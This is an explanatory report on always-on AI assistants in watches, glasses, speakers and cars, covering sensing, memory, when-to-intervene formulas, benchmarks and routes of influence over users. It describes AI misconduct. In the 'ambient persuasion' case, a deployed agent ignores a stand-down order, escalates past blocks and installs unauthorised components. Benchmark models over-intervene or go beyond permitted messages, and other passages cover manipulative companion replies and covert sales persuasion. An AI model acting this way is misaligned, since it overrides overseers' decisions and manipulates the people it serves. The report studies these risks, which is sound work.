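# Always-on AI assistants in wearables, homes and cars: influence, consent and evaluation

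## What is an always-on assistant, and what can one do today?

An always-on assistant is an AI system that observes a person's surroundings for much of the day and can respond without being asked. It may run in a watch, wristband, glasses, kitchen speaker or car. Manufacturers prefer the phrase "ambient AI". Amazon (2026) used it at the Consumer Electronics Show that January to describe products that are there when people need them and otherwise "disappear into the background". A person may use a chatbot for a few minutes a day, but an always-on assistant can be present at breakfast, in the car and in meetings, and it can speak first. If it changes what its user does or believes, it may do so gradually, through many interactions whose individual effects are too small to notice.

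A chatbot starts from what the user types or says to it. An always-on assistant differs in four ways, each a matter of degree. Its sensors run continuously, so it takes in things nobody chose to tell it. It has persistent memory, meaning it keeps information about a person and uses it across days and devices. It makes unprompted interventions, which are remarks, reminders, suggestions or actions that it starts itself. It can also act through other devices and accounts, for example to send a message or fill a shopping cart. Many chatbots now have some memory and can operate other software, so the main differences are continuous sensing and unprompted intervention.

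### One cycle, from kitchen to office

The easiest way to understand how such an assistant works is to follow one person through a morning. This example, about a hypothetical user named Ruth, combines features of several products.

When Ruth walks into the kitchen, the smart display on the counter recognises and greets her. Amazon's recent Echo Show displays combine a camera with microphones, ultrasound and Wi-Fi radar, which Amazon markets together as Omnisense.

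Current assistants rely mostly on a language model to interpret raw signals. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a sequence. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Many models now also take in sound and images. Here the model receives Ruth's identity, the time, a nine o'clock meeting from her calendar and a traffic report, and outputs that she will probably be late.

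The assistant stores some of this. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *VisionClaw* that current systems typically keep personal data as text outside the model, while the model itself stays the same. The assistant therefore gets to know Ruth by adding lines to a file, such as that she leaves at ten past eight on weekdays, and fetching the relevant ones later. No system can keep every camera frame, so the software also has to select, for instance by scoring each item for importance, recency and relevance.

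Next, the software determines whether to make a suggestion. This morning, the display suggests that Ruth leave early because traffic is heavy. Amazon gives this example for Alexa+, the version of its assistant that runs on language models.

In the car, Ruth asks the same assistant to delay her meeting by 15 minutes. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, presents Alexa+ as one assistant that customers can speak to at home, on the phone or in the car. To move the meeting, the model has to work as an agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as a calendar or a web browser. The model writes an action, ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the model, and the process repeats until the task is finished.

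An assistant present in both the kitchen and the car could then register whether Ruth reacted to its advice by leaving early. A chatbot that gave the same advice would have this information only if she told it. At the office, the cycle starts again with a different sensor when her watch picks up the delayed meeting and later shows her a summary.

Feedback of this kind can make an assistant better at its job, but it doesn't settle what that job should be. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what serves the people it acts for, as they would judge it when informed and free of pressure. The traffic warning clearly serves the user. Amazon's page gives a second example of a helpful remark, in which the assistant tells a customer that a gift she wanted to buy is on sale. Whether this serves her is harder to judge, because Amazon runs both the assistant and the shop.

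### Watches, wristbands, earbuds and glasses

The main difference among wearables is whether they process speech for hours at a time or wait for a wake word or a button press. A wake-word device's microphone is also always on, but a small program checks the sound for one phrase and discards the rest.

Apple's newest watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, can do the first. They went on sale on 18 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Apple’s new watches listen, summarise and chime while they do it*. If the wearer switches on Siri Recap, it takes notes on conversations through the day, or only at certain hours or places if the wearer prefers. Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026) reports that a small model on the watch first checks whether the wearer is taking part in the conversation. If so, the watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the paired iPhone.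 According to Apple, the phone transcribes the speech, condenses it to less than half its length and sends that text to Apple's servers, where a larger model writes the summary. A companion feature, Live Rewind, shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer presses the watch's crown twice.

Apple stresses that no audio recording exists at any stage, a point repeated in the headline of Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026). This matters little for what an assistant can remember, because a written digest of the day's talk does exist, and assistants store most of what they know as text anyway. The digest lasts up to seven days if the wearer chooses automatic deletion, and longer if the wearer saves it. Both features were still in beta on 2 December 2026, when Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*,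 reported that the watch had also summarised conversations he took no part in. Neither feature will be available in the European Union at first.

Siri Recap observes a great deal but volunteers little. It notifies the wearer when it starts and stops, and in the evening it points to the day's summaries. Amazon's Bee, a wristband that records and analyses conversations, volunteers more. In *AI devices that see, listen and record*, the CNN reporter Eadicicco describes wearing one for several months along with two other devices. At a board game night she mentioned that she would be moving in the autumn. When she next opened the Bee app, it gave her a useful reminder to book movers for October. It also told her that the move seemed to be causing anxiety about stability and her "sense of home", and advised her to photograph a favourite corner of her flat. She had felt no such anxiety. Amazon replied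 that Bee's insights can be less precise early on and that users can mark them as inaccurate. This is one reporter's anecdote, but a chatbot would not have produced either message, because both came from a remark she had made to her friends.

The other two devices were a clip-on recorder from the company Plaud and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. In Eadicicco's account, the glasses worked on request. In Lisbon, they took a photo of a monastery with her consent and told her about it. Samsung's glasses were due before the end of 2026, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm told reporters in June that some of the world's largest companies were developing AI pendants, pins and jewellery. Earbuds play a smaller part so far. Apple lists only watches and iPhones as hardware for Siri Recap, and turning on noise cancellation in AirPods pauses the summaries.

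Smart glasses deserve particular attention because they can capture images as well as sound. According to market figures cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), shipments of glasses without displays rose 210 percent from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. Besides cameras, glasses can carry eye trackers, motion sensors and physiological sensors. The paper still lists proactive help under human control as a direction for research, which suggests that the hardware is well ahead of what the assistants can do with it.

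### Homes and cars

The Google Home Speaker, on sale since 25 June 2026 for $99.99, activates when it hears its wake phrase. Chen and Alexander (2026) report in *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* that the microphone stays open briefly after each reply so that the user can ask a follow-up question, and that a switch mutes it. On its own, the speaker hardly counts as an always-on assistant. But a household can connect it to Google's Nest cameras, and a paying subscriber can then ask whether the dog got on the couch today, or for a summary of what happened while everyone was out. Google's Advanced subscription plan also includes a daily "Home Brief" of recorded camera events. Because a wake phrase limits only what one microphone passes on, the whole system may observe much more.

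Amazon's home devices come closer to the full definition. They also use a wake word for speech, but their Omnisense sensors register people and events without one. Alexa+ can start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, or warn that the garage door is unlocked after ten at night. If the user connects an account from Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, the assistant can suggest a quick workout or nudge the user when the best time for sleep approaches. The workout and sleep prompts matter most for a study of influence because they are aimed at the user's habits. Amazon's announcement gives no figures for how often such prompts occur or how often people follow them.

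Panos Panay, who heads Amazon's devices business, illustrated the idea with a story from home (Fortune, 2025). He comes in at ten at night, asks his family of six who fed the dog, and learns that nobody did. Alexa+ is meant to keep track of such things. Amazon counts more than 600 million Alexa devices in use, though many must be older models without the newer sensors. In October, Amazon (2026) added five products to the range, including a 16-inch display and a bedside clock.

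There is less public information about assistants in cars. Amazon announced on 6 January 2026 that Alexa+ would come to BMW vehicles, as part of what PPC Land (2026) calls its first appearance as built-in software on other companies' hardware. On this evidence, the car adds continuity, because drivers can use the same assistant that has access to their household's calendar and shopping list.

So far, OpenAI's device is known only from press reports. In February, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the device would be a speaker with a camera to gather information about its users and their surroundings. The company was also reportedly developing a lamp and considering glasses. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, summarised a July Bloomberg report describing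 a movable speaker without a screen that may use cameras, sensors and personal data to become more proactive. OpenAI reportedly planned to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027. By August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) described a doughnut-shaped device the size of a hockey puck, priced at $300 to $400. If these reports are right, the device would have all four defining properties from the start, but such plans can change.

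### VisionClaw: four authors and their glasses

Liu and colleagues logged what people did with VisionClaw, an assistant that combines continuous sensing, memory and the ability to act through other software. It uses a phone app to link Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to two pieces of AI software. The app sends sound and roughly one camera frame per second to Gemini Live, Google's model for spoken conversation. When the wearer asks for an action, Gemini Live passes the task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, write email, manage a calendar and search its own stored notes. The wearer hears the result as speech.

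Twelve volunteers first tried VisionClaw in a laboratory. Each did four tasks, such as turning a paper receipt into a digital note, with three setups: VisionClaw, the glasses without an agent, and an agent on a phone without a camera. They were 13 to 37 percent faster with VisionClaw, depending on the comparison, but every statistically significant difference between two setups involved the glasses without an agent. VisionClaw did not improve accuracy. People completed 85 percent of tasks with it, 90 percent with the phone agent and 98 percent with the glasses alone, where they did the final steps by hand. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

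Four of the researchers then wore the glasses in daily life during February and March 2026. Each used them on between 5 and 19 days, and together they made 555 spoken requests. They interacted with the assistant for 25.8 hours in all, or about 28 minutes per person on a day of use, so "always-on" here does not mean constant interaction. About two fifths of the requests used the camera, and the median wait for a response was 12 seconds.

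The requests grew more personal. In the first days the four mostly asked about weather, news and products. By the later weeks they were asking the assistant to combine calendar, email and lab notes into a briefing before a meeting. One had loaded years of Google, Facebook, ChatGPT and Evernote records into its memory and could ask, while on a walk, what had happened on that day five years earlier. Recording also became less deliberate. One wearer realised partway through a casual conversation that it was worth keeping, and told the assistant to save it, including what people had already said. Liu and colleagues see a loop in which use adds data, which makes the assistant more useful and so encourages more use.

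The loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The four users had built the system, understood how it worked and presumably wanted it to succeed. They were also adding new skills to the agent during the same weeks, so its growing memory is only one possible cause. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and homogeneous, and that its technical knowledge affected how it used the glasses and how much failure it tolerated. The study did not measure beliefs or wellbeing. Apart from one unprompted warning about a duplicate item in a shopping cart, VisionClaw acted only on request, so the study provides almost no evidence about unprompted intervention. It also used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have surpassed, so its findings on errors and delays will become outdated sooner than those on how people used the system.

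To find out whether the assistant caused a change, researchers would need a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign people to get the assistant or go without it, then compare the two groups. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance suggests that the assistant caused it.

Researchers often express the size of that gap in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much people vary; for many traits, about two thirds of a population fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose the people in a trial walk 7,000 steps a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2,500. A reminder that adds 500 steps then has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 8 percent of the others. Researchers can use this unit to compare a change in steps with a change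 in political opinion or loneliness, although a small effect on one may matter far more than a large effect on another.

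## How does it decide when to speak or act unasked?

Before the display in Ruth's kitchen could tell her to leave early, its software had to decide whether the warning was worth interrupting her breakfast. Researchers worked on this choice long before language models existed. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) traces the usual approach to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who treated it as a decision under uncertainty. The software has only uncertain evidence of what the user wants or is paying attention to, so it has to weigh the chance of helping against the disruption of interrupting.

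### The threshold

Let B be the benefit of a useful intervention, C the cost of an unwanted one, and p the probability that this particular intervention would be useful. Staying silent counts as zero. Speaking brings B with probability p and costs C the rest of the time, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. This is above zero only when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose an unwanted interruption is three times as bad as a useful one is good, so B = 1 and C = 3. The threshold is then 75 percent. An assistant that is 70 percent sure an interruption would be useful should keep quiet, even though it is probably right.

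B and C are hard to choose because they depend on the moment and on what the assistant intends to do. Missing a chance to help is more harmful near a deadline, and an interruption is less harmful when someone is visibly stuck. If an unwanted purchase is 99 times as bad as a wanted one is good, the assistant needs to be 99 percent sure before it buys anything. Horvitz's version therefore also lets the assistant ask the user or wait. A question is an interruption too, but it is much less harmful than a mistaken purchase.

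The threshold also depends on whose benefit B measures. A company that runs both the assistant and a shop could count its own revenue in B. This would lower the threshold for shopping suggestions, so the user would hear more of them, though each would be no more useful to the user than before.

### Why an accurate assistant can still be a nuisance

Most moments in a day don't call for help. Suppose an assistant considers 1,000 moments a day, of which 10 warrant an intervention. It catches 90 percent of those 10 and misfires on 2 percent of the other 990, which gives 9 useful interventions and about 20 unwanted ones. Fewer than a third of its interventions are useful, even though both error rates look low. With B = 1 and C = 3, the day's total is roughly 9 − 60 = −51, so the user would have been better off with the assistant switched off. To break even, the assistant would have to cut its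 misfire rate from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent.

This is the base-rate problem. When the thing to detect is rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces more false alarms than hits. The figure of 10 in 1,000 is invented, but *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) reports a measured rate for an assistant that listens to conversations and offers hints of one to three words, such as a name the wearer is trying to remember. In its test set of 28,058 pauses in conversation, 11.96 percent needed a hint. Talukder and Haque trained one small language model to pick those pauses, and it wrongly picked 3.5 percent of the others. The model's published scores imply that about three quarters of the pauses it picked needed a hint. If the same model ran where only 1 percent of moments called for help, that share would drop below one in five.

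Choosing the words was harder than choosing the moment. Only 24 percent of the hints both came at a suitable pause and exactly matched the reference answer, although this measure counts a near-synonym as wrong. The dialogues were text and partly synthetic, so the 12 percent figure is not an estimate of how often people need help in ordinary conversation.

An always-on assistant also has many chances to speak or act at the wrong time. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that by default reviews the user's activity every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. If 2 percent of those reviews led to a false alarm, the user would get nearly five an hour. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a competition for wearable assistants with an even shorter interval. The model watches video from the wearer's point of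 view and must output "interrupt" or "silent" about every eight seconds.

Developers can separate the decision to speak or act from the writing of the message. In the competition entry, a model that first made a yes-or-no choice scored much better than one that generated its whole response at once, and its developers could adjust how readily it spoke. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used a small separate model to make the decision, which takes about 11 milliseconds per event. Adding this model raised the share of suitable suggestions by one language model, Qwen3-8B, from 15 to 57 percent.

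### Needing help and accepting it

Whether an intervention would be "useful" combines two questions. Ruth may need a reminder about her meeting and still wave it away because she is on the phone. She may also accept a summary of an email that she could have read in ten seconds. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate the two separately, as the probability that the user needs help (p_need) and the probability that the user would accept it if offered (p_accept). Their system speaks only if

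p_accept ≥ C / (C + p_need × B)

Here B is the loss from missing a chance to help, and it plays the same role as the benefit did before. The formula comes from comparing two expected losses. Speaking causes a loss of C if the user would refuse, so its expected loss is (1 − p_accept) × C. Silence causes a loss of B if the user needs help and would have accepted it, so its expected loss is p_accept × p_need × B. Speaking is the better choice when its expected loss is no larger than that of silence, and rearranging this condition gives the formula.

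With B = 1 and C = 3, the threshold is still 0.75 if Ruth certainly needs help. It rises to 0.86 if the need is 50 percent likely and to 0.97 if it is 10 percent likely. The less likely she is to need help, the surer the assistant must be that she would welcome it. In about 11 percent of cases, the first estimate of acceptance falls within 0.1 of the threshold, and PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning before deciding.

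Fu and colleagues tested a model trained this way on 233 clips of computer activity and daily life from an existing benchmark for comparing AI systems. It detected 99 percent of the moments that called for help, and 23 percent of its suggestions were false alarms, compared with 28 percent for the larger model it learned from and about 50 percent for an earlier system built for the same task. When the researchers removed the estimate of need and relied on acceptance alone, the reported false-alarm rate rose to 62.5 percent. The precision reported with it implies a rate closer to 54 percent, but either figure is more than double the full system's. The researchers attribute the increase to people often accepting helpful suggestions that come at the wrong time.

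These results are encouraging, but they don't cleanly test the formula. According to an appendix to the paper, all the reported results came from code that uses a different formula, in which the threshold rises with need instead of falling. Three language models, including the teacher, decided the correct answers by majority vote. Seven volunteers who labelled 229 events agreed with the vote 89 percent of the time, so the labels are probably reasonable. A bigger obstacle to applying the numbers in a kitchen or car is that most of the benchmark's training examples call for help, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues note, while most moments there presumably don't.

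### Who says what the right moment was?

To score an assistant's timing, researchers need to know when it should have intervened. Of three recent benchmarks, one determines this from what users did, one from written descriptions of their routines, and one from human judges.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted a moment as calling for help if the user turned to an AI system at that point. The data came from more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, recorded with a screenshot every second. The test mixed moments that called for help with similar-looking ones that did not, and the published scores imply that each kind made up about half of it. The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. Most models predicted a need for help too often. GPT-4o-mini, for example, flagged 96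 percent of the moments that called for help, but only 53 percent of the moments it flagged were correct.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Tang and colleagues found that the models tended to overthink simple situations and imagine future problems instead of assessing what the user needed now. An assistant that reasons this way can offer help with a need it has imagined. Giving the models a graph of each user's past habits helped more, raising average accuracy from 54 to 60 percent. Training one small model on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57 to 74 percent, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62 percent.

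Real behaviour is a good source of evidence, but it doesn't directly show when people would welcome help they haven't asked for. Someone who opens a chatbot wants help at that moment but may still dislike an assistant that offers it first, while someone who doesn't open one might have been glad of a hint.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants against correct answers set in advance. Its four invented users, including a student and a grandmother, each have a profile with fixed habits, such as switching off the morning alarm on Friday nights. The assistant operates a simulated Android phone and sees a log of the user's past actions, but not the profile. In 64 of the tasks, it gets no instruction and must decide whether to act, ask first or stay silent. If it asks, a language model playing the user accepts or refuses. For these tasks, software can check outcomes such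 as whether the alarm is off, and whether the assistant carried on after a refusal.

The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 84 percent of the easier unprompted tasks and 53 percent of the harder ones. Of its failures, 60 percent were interventions that the user's routine did not justify, 20 percent were missed interventions, and most of the rest were mistakes in operating the phone. In 5 percent it persisted after the user had said no, but the scores imply only 20 failures in all, so this was a single case. Chen and colleagues also measured how often models stopped after a refusal. Qwen3.5-122B did best, stopping 83 percent of the time.

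An assistant that rarely acts can look safe even if it often fails to act when it should. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, stayed silent in 74 percent of the cases where it should have, but acted in only 32 percent of the cases that called for action.

In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twenty trained human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in 400 invented scenarios about everyday matters such as travel, health and family. The models could search a fictional person's email, calendar, files and other records before choosing whether to do nothing, send a reminder, prepare an action or carry it out. Doing nothing could count as a correct response. The annotators accepted 73 percent of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 70 percent from Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 percent from the weakest model.

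Acting too early or doing too much accounted for 61 percent of the rejected responses. The value of restraint is clearest in a comparison of two Google models at the same 623 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and annotators accepted its responses at a rate 15 percentage points lower. When annotators rejected a response despite its good timing, reminders mostly offered too little help, while completed actions mostly went beyond what the user had allowed. In one scenario, the user's records permitted a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 found this restriction but then sent a message that added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

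HALO tests the most recent models of the three benchmarks and uses human judgement, which is the most direct evidence of whether people would want an intervention. But its annotators judged on behalf of a fictional person, and only one annotator judged each response. People in the same conversation may also disagree about the right moment to intervene. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) collected timing judgements from the participants in real group chats, allowed several acceptable moments and treated lasting disagreement as genuine variation.

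None of the three benchmarks uses sound from a room, and each tests one moment or task at a time. HALO resets its simulated world before each response, so annotators never judge a reminder that follows many others in the same week. In all three, models intervene too readily. This probably also holds for always-on devices, which have far more opportunities to intervene, but the exact scores probably don't carry over.

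### Why a "yes" is weak evidence of benefit

In their survey of smart glasses, Gao and colleagues warn against measuring success by how often people accept suggestions, because a wearer may accept a suggestion without benefiting from it, or dismiss one without having a permanent preference against it. The measure is tempting because a company with millions of users can count acceptances automatically, without annotators.

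Acceptance can be a misleading measure of a suggestion's value, partly because people accept what is easy to judge. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user is likely to accept a proposal when its added value exceeds a penalty for how hard it is to evaluate. A modest suggestion that takes a second to check can therefore win acceptance more easily than a much better one that takes ten minutes. An assistant designed to maximise acceptance would drift towards modest, easily checked suggestions. It would also learn little about its user, since it could predict most of the answers in advance. The paper derives these results from assumptions about how people choose, so they don't measure how often acceptance misleads.

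Dismissals are also ambiguous, because a user may be rejecting the timing of a suggestion rather than its content. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI helper that commented on their moves, and four of them complained about the interruptions. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it. If the software had recorded each dismissal as a rejection of the content, it would have learned the wrong preference.

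Asking users whether they benefited is only somewhat better than counting clicks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of unprompted coding suggestions, 66 percent of participants reported that the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster. Participants also took less time to interpret these suggestions than answers they had requested. Neither result shows that they finished sooner or wrote better code.

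A larger problem is that acceptance doesn't show what would have happened without the suggestion. If Ruth was already putting on her coat when the display told her to leave, her compliance is no evidence that the warning helped. If she buys a gift because the assistant mentioned a sale, the purchase counts as a success whether or not she regrets it a week later. Even PRISM's formula has this gap, because it doesn't penalise a suggestion that the user accepts but didn't need. Training an assistant on users' approval builds the same error into its behaviour.

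### Acting on something it merely read

The benchmarks concern assistants that misjudge what a user wants. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, report a case where the user's wishes were on record. Their university lab ran an agent around the clock for daily research work, with almost unlimited control over the computer it ran on. One day it recommended installing a new software tool. A second AI agent, responsible for oversight, objected, and the researcher in charge agreed to wait. The first agent received an instruction to stand down and acknowledged it.

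Six hours later, the researcher forwarded the agent a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion. The thread was ordinary enthusiastic writing for human programmers and contained no hidden instructions. When the researcher asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had found. The researcher replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", but the agent took this as approval and began installing the tool. Each time something blocked it, it tried a more powerful method, until it attempted a command that required administrator rights. The researcher noticed after twelve minutes and told it to stop. By then it had added 107 unauthorised components and overwritten the list of its own skills. The lab discovered the full damage only days later.

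Cuadros and Maiga propose the term "ambient persuasion" for cases like this, in which an AI system takes an unauthorised action after seeing ordinary content that wasn't written to manipulate AI systems. They caution that this one case can't show whether the thread influenced the agent. The agent was already inclined to get the tool before it saw the thread, it had written guidelines both to ask first and to be resourceful before asking, and no software blocked the action. Those factors alone may explain what it did, and the only way to find out would be to repeat the situation with and without the thread.

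Still, always-on assistants seem to face similar conditions. A language model receives instructions and information in the same stream of text and does not always distinguish them. A chatbot's text comes largely from its user, but an always-on assistant also picks up television adverts, a podcast host praising a product, a guest's opinions and one side of a phone call. People say "sure", "go on" and "let's do it" to each other all day, and the assistant has to recognise that they aren't talking to it. An agent in the lab misread one such word in a typed conversation with a single person, which is a much easier setting than a family dinner.

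Few home devices have anything like that agent's freedom to act, so the damage would usually be smaller, perhaps an unwanted order or a message to the wrong person. Cuadros and Maiga consider the most important weakness to be that the instruction to stand down existed only as a message, which the agent could weigh against everything else it had read. They recommend that separate software enforce such refusals, and that the agent get fresh permission before each step that gives it more control. Even with little access, an assistant has the same weakness if it stores Ruth's "don't order that" as one more line in its memory file.

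## In what ways can it influence the person it watches?

When the kitchen display reminds Ruth to leave early, the reminder works only if she does, so influence alone is no sign that something has gone wrong. The source of the influence matters more. The maker or an advertiser may seek it, as when a shop pays for the assistant to suggest its products. Training may produce it without anyone asking for it. *REALab* (2020) points out that a personal assistant that learns from its user's feedback has an incentive to influence that feedback. Influence may also follow from usefulness alone, even if no company wants it. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, cite studies that link satellite navigation to a decline in specific mental skills.

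### Picking the moment and the subject

An assistant that can detect when an interruption is welcome can also detect when its user is likely to say yes. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a two-week study in which 18 people used a support chatbot that sometimes spoke first. They accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate. The same people judged both the moment and the suggestion, so part of that difference may arise because both judgments reflect the same opinion.

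*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested manipulative replies sent when people tried to end a chat with a companion chatbot. These replies, such as a hint that the person was about to miss something, raised further engagement by up to 14 times. Replies that seemed needy or controlling provoked anger, and many people kept answering only out of politeness.

An always-on assistant can time its suggestions to a person's state, even when the person hasn't described it. A chatbot can react to a goodbye because the user types it, but a watch can detect a short night and a fast pulse, and a speaker can detect that the flat has been silent since seven. If Ruth comes home late, tired and alone, the display could suggest ordering dinner. A delivery app could send a notification at the same hour, but it would have little information about her state. This timing could emerge without anyone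 planning it, if the software learns from past acceptances that suggestions work better late in the evening.

Tiredness doesn't always make people easier to persuade, though. In *Graphing the Everyday* (2026), exhausted people resisted a voice assistant's prompts to exercise even when they had free time, and preferred suggestions that lengthened a walk they were already taking. Presumably it's easier to sell a tired person a takeaway but harder to get them to go for a run, so how much it helps the assistant to know that Ruth is tired depends on what it is suggesting.

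An always-on assistant can also choose the subject, because it can speak first. It can mention a gift that is on sale and leave out a cheaper one elsewhere. Speech narrows the choice further, and *Trademarks in the Age of Automated Commerce* (Sevastianova, 2023) notes that Alexa announces only a couple of purchase options. Omissions can be innocent, since an assistant that speaks ten times a day has to leave out nearly everything. But Ruth cannot argue with an omission as she could with a remark.

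*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can deliberately steer people toward sponsored products. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. On a search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, which is about what chance would give. With a chatbot that showed those books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent did, which was not reliably more. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2 percent. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered it only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion lowered it further, to 40.7 percent, but then only 15 percent of people noticed any bias.

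So advocacy strongly affected what people chose, while the order of the options had little effect. But these people had come to pick a book and didn't care much which one. About two thirds would rather have had a dollar than the book they chose. It would be harder to persuade Ruth with an unprompted remark about something she had no plan to buy.

### Acting first and writing the record

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove options or alter the incentives. Defaults are the standard example. According to figures cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), automatic enrolment in American retirement plans raised participation among new hires from 49 to 86 percent.

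An always-on assistant can set defaults for choices that never involved a form, such as the temperature of the bedroom or the route home. If Ruth's car starts navigating to a supermarket because her shopping list is long, she can still drive elsewhere, but she has to override the route. Acting first goes further than a notification, which only suggests an action. Once the assistant has filled the cart, Ruth is deciding whether she minds the items enough to remove them, rather than whether she wants them. The maker may choose the default for profit, or the software may repeat last week's order because that is convenient, so that Ruth keeps buying the same brand all year. The pension figure probably overstates the effect of defaults in a kitchen, because people put off decisions about retirement saving, while few would let a wrong dinner order stand.

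Summaries influence how the user later remembers events. Siri Recap's digests are much shorter than the conversations they cover, so they have to leave things out, which can distort what happened even if no one intends it. If Ruth reads that evening that her meeting "ended in disagreement", she may come to remember a quarrel and forget that everyone was laughing by the end. The CNN reporter whose Bee wristband detected anxiety about her move could dismiss this because she remembered how she had felt, but a year later the note might be clearer than her memory. A chatbot can usually summarise only the account its user gives it, whereas an always-on assistant may write the first account itself.

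The evidence that an assistant's daily summaries could distort a person's memory is indirect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot interviewed people about a video they had watched and increased their false memories of it. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) found that AI-edited images and videos can also implant false memories. Neither experiment used a summary of the person's own day, which is probably less suggestive than an interview but would be repeated every evening.

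### What builds up over months

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that repeating an answer can change how credible it appears. If a watch tells its wearer most mornings that she slept badly, after a few months she may describe herself as a bad sleeper, even if nobody at the company set out to convince her. A phone app can repeat itself too, but an always-on assistant can repeat the point through the watch, the kitchen display and the car. She may feel that three sources agree, even though all three rely on the same memory file.

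The effect of repeated remarks doesn't grow without limit, because people also forget. Suppose each day's remark moves a belief by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and 5 percent of the accumulated change fades by the next day. The change grows until the daily loss equals the daily gain, at 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 points. If only 1 percent fades, the limit is 10 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that a forecast of cumulative influence depends as much on the rate of fading as on the size of each day's effect.

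Li and colleagues observe that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed. After 200 correct traffic warnings, Ruth may stop checking the map. When the same voice recommends a garage for the rattle under her car, she may take that advice too, although accurate traffic warnings are no evidence that it recommends good garages. An always-on assistant has far more chances than a chatbot to build trust by being right about small things that its user can check. A company can later exploit this trust even if it didn't set out to build it. In an essay for VentureBeat, the augmented-reality researcher Louis Rosenberg warns that people may not be able to tell when an assistant has switched from helping them to influencing them.

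Finally, the assistant can learn which approach works on a particular person. Ruth might ignore a reminder that walking is healthy but respond to being told that her sister has already walked further. As with the traffic warning, the assistant can check the result itself, in this case by counting her steps.

It also takes many attempts to learn this about one person. Suppose one kind of prompt works on Ruth 30 percent of the time and another 40 percent. To tell them apart with the reliability that researchers usually want from a trial, the software would need about 350 attempts with each. That would take about 140 days at five prompts a day, or more than 13 years at one chatbot conversation a week. These are not minimum times, because software can start favouring the better prompt much earlier and can borrow from what worked on similar users. Ruth may also change while the software is learning.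 The maker might use the method to sell her things or to get her walking, and a system trained on whether people accept its prompts could learn the method without being told to.

### Yeung's hypernudge

Several of these routes can operate together, and the result is called a "hypernudge". In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) compared a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Both steer drivers without forcing them, but the hump slows down ambulances along with speeding cars, while Google Maps tracks each vehicle and the traffic around it. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, the app works out new guidance from the car's new position.

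Yeung describes feedback in three directions. The system adjusts a person's options as their behaviour and surroundings change. It sends data back to the designer, who can store it and use it for something else. It also adjusts each person's options based on trends across the whole population. Yeung considers this kind of steering unobtrusive and very powerful, partly because one company can apply it to millions of people at once.

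Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, objects that personalisation alone is nothing new. With little more than a short script, school districts have sent students different text messages depending on how far they had got with a financial aid form. Mills defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback, which is a more useful definition for always-on assistants. A display that tells Ruth at eight every morning to leave early is an ordinary nudge. It becomes part of a hypernudge if the car reports whether she left and the assistant uses that to change the next day's message.

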